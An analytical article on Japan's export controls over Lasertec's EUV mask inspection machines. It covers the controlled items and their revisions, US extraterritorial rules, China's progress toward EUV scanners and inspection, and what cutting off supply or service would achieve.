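The rules added 23 kinds of equipment and materials to the list of goods that need an export licence. METI's summary lists 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The inspection entry covers equipment designed to inspect mask blanks or patterned masks for EUV lithography, the work Lasertec's EUV machines do. It is item フ (fu) of Article 6, paragraph 17, of METI's ordinance.

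Item フ defines the equipment only by its purpose, with no threshold for wavelength, sensitivity or speed. It therefore covers ABICS and ACTIS, any DUV machine that Lasertec designed for EUV masks, and any slower or less sensitive version of these machines. By contrast, the entry for DUV scanners sets a numerical limit, calculated from the wavelength of the light and the numerical aperture of the lens.

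The wording does leave out machines designed only for older masks, such as the MATRICS X712.

Exporters also need a licence for parts and accessories, for software designed to run the listed machines, and for the technology needed to design or manufacture those machines. The rule therefore still has some effect after a sale, because machines in use need spare parts.

METI listed several related products at the same time, including machines that coat EUV blanks with their mirror layers, machines that make EUV pellicles, and the pellicles themselves. A company trying to build an EUV mask supply chain would face Japanese export controls at several steps.

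### Who needs a licence

The rules name no target country, although many press reports described them as aimed at China. *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a set of translations from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the rules apply regardless of destination.

Jiji Press reports that exports to China need an individual licence from METI, while exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Lasertec's biggest customers are in those three places, so the rules put little burden on most of its business. The rules depend on the machine's destination rather than the buyer's nationality, so exporters can't use the simpler procedure for a foreign-owned fab in China.

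Companies can still export goods that require a licence if METI gives permission. METI says the requirement is meant to prevent military use of the technology. The ordinance lists the goods that need permission but does not set out how often METI will grant it. Khan argued that controls would have little effect unless officials started from a presumption of refusal, because American officials usually approved applications when they judged them case by case.

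### What has changed since

Japan has revised its controls several times, but METI's listed equipment changes for 2024 and 2025 did not alter item フ.

| In force | Main changes | Effect on mask inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment and materials added | EUV mask and blank inspection machines need a licence |
| 8 September 2024 | Thresholds revised for some of the 23; certain electron microscopes added | No change to item フ |
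| 28 May 2025 | Wafer inspection, alignment measurement, EUV masks and advanced AI chips added | No change to item フ, but the masks need a licence too |
| 9 October 2025 | Wider checks on goods outside the main list | May affect some unlisted inspection machines |

In its briefing on the 2024 changes, METI explained that the new thresholds were meant to keep a level playing field with other countries' controls. The electron microscopes added in those changes are designed to image chip circuitry, so they are not mask inspection machines either.

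The 2025 revision was broader. METI opened a draft to public comment, and the draft was more technically detailed than the earlier rules, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025).

According to METI's briefing on the 2025 changes, the new entry for wafer inspection covers machines for patterned wafers at least 300 mm across that are designed to find defects of 21 nm or smaller. To be covered, a machine must also have either a light source with a wavelength below 400 nm or one of several kinds of electron beam. This matters for masks because a fab can look for a mask defect indirectly, by printing a wafer and checking whether the same flaw repeats across it. Japanese machines that could do this at fine detail have also needed an export licence since May 2025.

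The same revision also lists EUV masks, with or without a pellicle, so a Chinese company that could not inspect its own masks would now need METI's permission to buy finished ones from Japan.

Japan also began to control advanced AI chips directly. The controls cover chips that can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and that meet a threshold of 6,000 for total processing performance. METI calculates this performance by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip with two processors, each performing 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400.

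The October 2025 change revised the supplementary controls, which apply to goods outside the main list when the buyer or intended use raises concern. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that publishes guidance for exporters, describes a new group of specified items that includes integrated circuits and inspection equipment. Exporters of these items must check the end user even for ordinary destinations. This requirement could apply to some Lasertec machines that item フ leaves out, depending on how METI classifies them.

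### American rules that reach Japan

US export rules can also cover a machine built in Yokohama, because the foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 the department extended the rule to a range of foreign-made chipmaking tools bound for China, including tools that contain a chip made with American technology, as almost any modern inspection machine does.

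The department exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other partner countries. This left Japan's own list as the main control on direct shipments from Lasertec to China. But the United States can withdraw the exemption, which gives Japan a reason to keep its rules close to the American ones. Khan had recommended a similar balance in 2021, with allied countries adopting matching controls and applying them sparingly beyond their borders.

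### What Lasertec can sell in China

China is unlikely to have been a large market for Lasertec's EUV machines even before the 2023 rules, since its fabs had no EUV scanners for volume production. Lasertec's filings also show the most it could have sold to Chinese-owned companies. Buyers other than TSMC, Intel and Samsung accounted for 23.0 percent of sales in the year to June 2023 and 17.4 percent, or about ¥37bn, a year later. Those buyers included SK Hynix, HOYA and AGC, so sales to Chinese-owned companies must have been lower.

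This is a limit on sales to Chinese companies, not on shipments to China, because the three big customers could have ordered machines for plants there.

Lasertec has several products that item フ does not cover. Its *Business and Core Technology* lists laser microscopes and inspection machines for silicon carbide wafers and for the large masks used to make flat-panel displays. The company describes its display-mask machines as a de facto industry standard. Products outside semiconductors are a tiny part of its worldwide sales, so any larger business in China would have to come from semiconductor tools outside EUV, such as inspection machines for older masks and silicon carbide wafers.

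## How much would cutting off these machines achieve?

Denying China EUV mask inspection machines achieves little today because China has no EUV scanner that can print chips. All its advanced processors are made with DUV scanners that its fabs bought from ASML, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. These processors include the Kirin 9030, a phone chip that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes for Huawei. The scanners print with 193 nm light, so a 193 nm inspection machine already provides actinic inspection of their masks. An ACTIS could not inspect these masks because their glass absorbs EUV light.

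Scanners made in China don't change this. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, reportedly planned to build about five DUV scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. They would print the finest layers by splitting each one across several masks, as SMIC already does on its ASML machines. Every extra mask needs inspecting, so losing DUV mask inspection would hurt China's advanced chipmaking more today than losing EUV mask inspection. But Lasertec has competitors in DUV inspection, and Chinese mask shops presumably already own imported inspection machines.

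### How close is China to an EUV scanner?

Mask inspection could become a separate obstacle once China has a working EUV scanner. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. Its main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

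Other Chinese groups are working on the light source alone.

| Date of report | Project | Progress | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Shenzhen scanner prototype | Generates EUV light | Working chips, precise optics |
| Mid-2026 | Source led by Lin Nan, formerly of ASML | Turns 3.42% of laser energy into EUV light | About 5.5% needed commercially |
| Mid-2026 | Source at Harbin Institute of Technology | About 100 W | ASML's production sources deliver about 600 W |
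| October 2026 | Source from the start-up Langdao Silex | More than 15 W | Three to five years from mass production |

The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Experts cited in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within ten years. TrendForce also sees no near-term threat to ASML in its market research report *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026). These forecasts are compatible because commercial production can come many years after a first working chip. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips did not follow until 2019.

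CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* warns that Chinese companies and local governments exaggerate their progress to win recognition and funding from Beijing. This is a good reason to doubt claims made at exhibitions, such as Langdao's, but it applies less to the Shenzhen prototype, which the government tried to keep secret.

A laboratory making its first few EUV chips could tolerate very low yields and would hardly need an ACTIS, but a factory making AI processors in volume would need clean masks for every EUV layer. How much the lack of an ACTIS would hold that factory back depends on how well other methods can inspect its masks.

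### Making EUV chips without ACTIS

Chipmakers started volume production with EUV in 2019, the year Lasertec launched ACTIS. By then, engineers had been asking for an actinic machine to inspect patterned masks for more than 20 years. *Enabling EUVL high-volume manufacturing with actinic patterned mask inspection*, by Lasertec's Tchikoulaeva, Miyai and colleagues (2020), calls the lack of one the last major gap in EUV mask equipment. Chipmakers started production before that gap was filled, which is the strongest evidence that advanced chips don't require an ACTIS.

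Before ACTIS existed, chipmakers inspected EUV masks mainly with DUV light. This took three to five hours per mask, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Searching For EUV Mask Defects*, which was written during that period. KLA improved the results by changing the polarisation of the light and scanning a mask more than once, but DUV inspection still missed phase defects and some small errors in the pattern.

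Sources disagree about which generations of EUV masks DUV machines can inspect. *Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography* (Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues, 2019) cites tests in which DUV machines gave too little contrast on masks for the 5 nm generation. All five authors worked for Lasertec, which was selling its own actinic machine, the ACTIS. *A new 193nm inspection tool for N3 EUV mask inspection* (Huang, Wang and Lai, 2023) reports tests of a newer DUV machine on masks for TSMC's 3 nm generation. Huang, Wang and Lai wanted a cheaper alternative to actinic inspection, and found that the machine detected every printable defect they were looking for.

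That result is good evidence against the claim that advanced chips need an ACTIS. But the machine was Lasertec's X9ULTRA, so a customer cut off from the whole company would lose it too and have to rely on KLA. Also, the success Huang and colleagues report was in die-to-die inspection, which cannot check the single-chip masks used for the largest AI processors. TSMC was developing its own software to check those masks by comparing the X9ULTRA's images with the design.

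Electron-beam inspection is sharper, with a sensitivity of about 3 nm, and mask makers had it before 2019. But it misses most phase defects, and a single-beam machine is too slow to search a whole mask. Several companies were developing faster multi-beam machines, although electrons in neighbouring beams disturb one another.

The third method is a print check, in which the fab prints some wafers and inspects those instead of the mask. The fab searches them first with an optical machine and then with an electron microscope, because the optical machine misses small flaws. Unlike the other two methods, a print check can reveal phase defects, since the scanner supplies the EUV light. But some defects print on one chip and not on the next, and a 10 percent change in a feature's width is hard to find on a wafer.

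Print checks are also slow and expensive. Judging a suspect defect this way can take almost three days and ties up a scanner that costs around $250 million. Jed Rankin, an engineer at the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, told Semiconductor Engineering that print checks were viable in early volume production but not sustainable in the long term.

One reason is that chipmakers began with a few EUV layers per chip and then added more. Suppose, for illustration, that inspection misses a fatal defect on 5 percent of masks. A set of masks for four EUV layers would be free of fatal defects 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴), but a set for 20 layers only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). The fab would have to print wafers to find the bad masks, then repair or replace them before starting production.

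Pellicles are another reason, since they block DUV inspection. Visible light passes through the silicon membranes that chipmakers used in 2019, but the image is too coarse. Without an actinic machine, a fab can take the pellicle off, clean and inspect the mask, and put the pellicle back. Bryan Kasprowicz of the mask maker Photronics calls this routine a burden in Semiconductor Engineering's *Experts at the Table*. The fab could also leave the pellicle off and accept the risk from particles.

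TSMC's engineers have since credited actinic inspection with making volume production of 5 nm and 3 nm chips possible. That probably overstates its importance, given the results with the X9ULTRA. A chipmaker without ACTIS would more likely produce fewer good chips, more slowly and at a higher cost.

The history before 2019 gives less reason to think a company could manage without Lasertec's machine for inspecting mask blanks. Lasertec launched that machine, ABICS, in 2017, and Miyai and colleagues report that every supplier of EUV blanks was using actinic inspection two years later. Volume production therefore never had to manage without actinic blank inspection. A print check finds a phase defect too late for the mask shop to hide it under the absorber, and the shop may then have to attempt a difficult repair or make a new mask. For a Chinese company starting from scratch, ABICS could be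 harder to do without than ACTIS.

### China's own mask inspection

Chinese researchers are working on actinic inspection, but there is no public sign of a Chinese machine on sale. *Emulation of synchrotron radiation high-resolution actinic review for EUV mask* (Su, Liu et al., 2025) simulates a new lens for a microscope at a particle accelerator in Shanghai. In theory, the lens could resolve lines 12 nm wide in one direction and 22 nm in the other. The microscope would examine known defects rather than search a whole mask, and a mask shop can't install an accelerator.

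An August 2026 survey by the Chinese technology site TMTPost, *国产量检测要开始用EUV了* ("Chinese metrology and inspection is about to start using EUV"), profiles mostly start-ups and university spin-offs developing light sources, and concludes that the industry is at an early stage. Lin Nan founded one of these companies in August 2025. Lin's team at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute had also filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, according to Reuters. Another company, Hefei Lumiverse, sells a desktop EUV source mainly to universities and laboratories, according to *China shrinks EUV*, a blog post by the distributor IBS Electronics.

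China may nevertheless be closer to having a light source for inspection than one for a scanner. EEJournal (2014) estimated that inspection needs at most 20 W of EUV light, and sometimes less than 1 W, while printing chips takes about 100 W or more. Langdao's 15 W could therefore be enough for an inspection machine, though it is far below the 250 W that ASML had in 2018.

For inspection, the brightness of the glowing spot matters more than total power. Langdao's source reaches 100 watts per square millimetre per steradian (a unit of solid angle), according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). *Development progress of Gigaphoton's LPP EUV light source for inspection systems* (2024) gives 120 for the Japanese company's source, which is designed for mask inspection. The gap in endurance is bigger, since Gigaphoton's source ran for 1,500 hours and Langdao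 promises just over 100. Langdao's figures are hard to compare with other companies' because it does not state where it measured the output, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026).

An inspection machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors, and optics are the Shenzhen project's weak point. A machine could avoid imaging mirrors by recording how the mask scatters light and computing the picture from that. Huazhong University of Science and Technology has proposed a quick scan for scattered light, followed by computed images of the suspicious spots. A Swiss project called RESCAN uses a related method and aims to inspect a full mask in seven hours, which would still be slower than the DUV machines of a decade ago.

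A lack of money is unlikely to stop China. KLA halted its actinic project after failing to raise $500 million from the industry, whereas China's latest state chip fund has $47.5 billion and is shifting towards lithography and design software. Development time could be a bigger obstacle. The research behind ACTIS began in 2001, 18 years before the product came out, although a follower who knows the machine is possible should need less time. A secret project may also be further along than any public one, as the Shenzhen scanner was.

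### Cutting off existing customers

Nearly all the chipmakers that depend on Lasertec's EUV machines are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A cutoff would therefore have a large immediate effect only if it targeted fabs in friendly countries.

Japan could order a cutoff by withdrawing the simpler export procedure for those places and refusing licences. The United States could try to do the same with its foreign direct product rule, but it would need a new measure, since its December 2024 measure covers tools bound for China. Lasertec could also refuse to sell, but three customers provide most of its sales, so refusing would ruin the company.

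Cutting off new machines would take effect slowly. Fabs would keep the machines they have and run them harder, and the shortage would appear as they opened new production lines or moved to finer patterns. The shortage would be more serious during a change of equipment. ASML and TSMC announced in September 2026 that they want to replace today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones for High-NA EUV. TSMC plans a pilot line by 2031 and full readiness by 2033 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*). Inspection machines built for 6-inch masks almost certainly can't handle 12-inch ones, so the plan will depend on new machines for a few years.

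Stopping service would hurt sooner. TSMC's engineers considered it an achievement when a light source of the kind ACTIS uses ran stably for a month. No public data show how long an ACTIS would keep running without Lasertec's help. Export controls could stop spare parts and technical data from leaving Japan, but Lasertec's staff in Taiwan and South Korea might still do routine work until the parts ran out.

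The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban companies from selling new DUV scanners to five Chinese chipmakers and from servicing the ones they already have. It would give Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to adopt matching rules. The bill had not become law by that summer, but Chinese fabs were already preparing by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep old ASML machines running. Keeping an ACTIS running this way would be much harder, because so few exist to strip for parts.

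A service ban works against China's DUV chipmaking because Chinese fabs own hundreds of foreign machines. It would not work the same way for EUV mask inspection, because China isn't known to have an ACTIS. Lasertec's service therefore gives Japan leverage over its allies but almost none over China.

### Lasting control or faster replacement?

People who favour controls argue that a few allied countries can control the supply for many years, because the equipment is hard to copy. China's fabs still have no EUV scanner, seven years after the Netherlands blocked the sale. In a 2022 brief for CSET, Andre Barbe and Will Hunt argue that controls last longer when allies adopt them together. If one country acts alone, its companies can serve China from factories abroad. Extending the rules to foreign products may stop this for a while, but it encourages toolmakers to redesign their machines without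 that country's technology. If Washington overrode Tokyo on mask inspection, Lasertec would have a reason to remove American parts from its machines.

The argument against a ban is that it guarantees a market for Chinese replacements. Chinese fabs bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Controls probably sped up this shift, though CSIS notes that China's campaign for self-sufficiency began before them. Chinese suppliers account for more than 40 percent of purchases in etching and thin-film deposition but only 18 percent in lithography, where they mostly supply machines for older chips and packaging.

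For Lasertec's EUV machines, this objection has less force than usual. Japan has required licences for them since 2023, so Chinese engineers already have good reason to build their own. Selling them the machines now would weaken that incentive, but would also let them take the machines apart. The Shenzhen team built its scanner by copying ASML's technology, partly with components salvaged from older ASML machines. The prototype also contains restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources, so some components have got past Japan's controls. Such parts would help Chinese engineers copy ACTIS, but a complete machine would be much harder to smuggle, and its owner could not get service from Lasertec.

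The objection is much stronger for existing customers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have had little need for a second supplier while Lasertec kept delivering. If a government threatened that supply, they could fund a competitor, and the $500 million that KLA once sought is roughly the price of two EUV scanners. Using the leverage even once might end it, although a competitor's machines would take years to arrive.

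### If Lasertec stopped by accident

An earthquake, a fire or the failure of a key supplier could interrupt Lasertec's work without any government involvement, and the interruption would affect every advanced chipmaker at the same time. Lasertec's outside manufacturers would provide some protection if its own sites were damaged, but less if a supplier of light sources or optical parts failed.

Production would probably slow rather than stop. Fabs could inspect more masks with DUV machines and do more print checks, but each print check takes scanner time away from making chips. The loss would matter most when fabs introduce a new chip, because that requires a whole set of new masks. AI companies and phone makers, which use the same fabs, would then wait longer for new processors.
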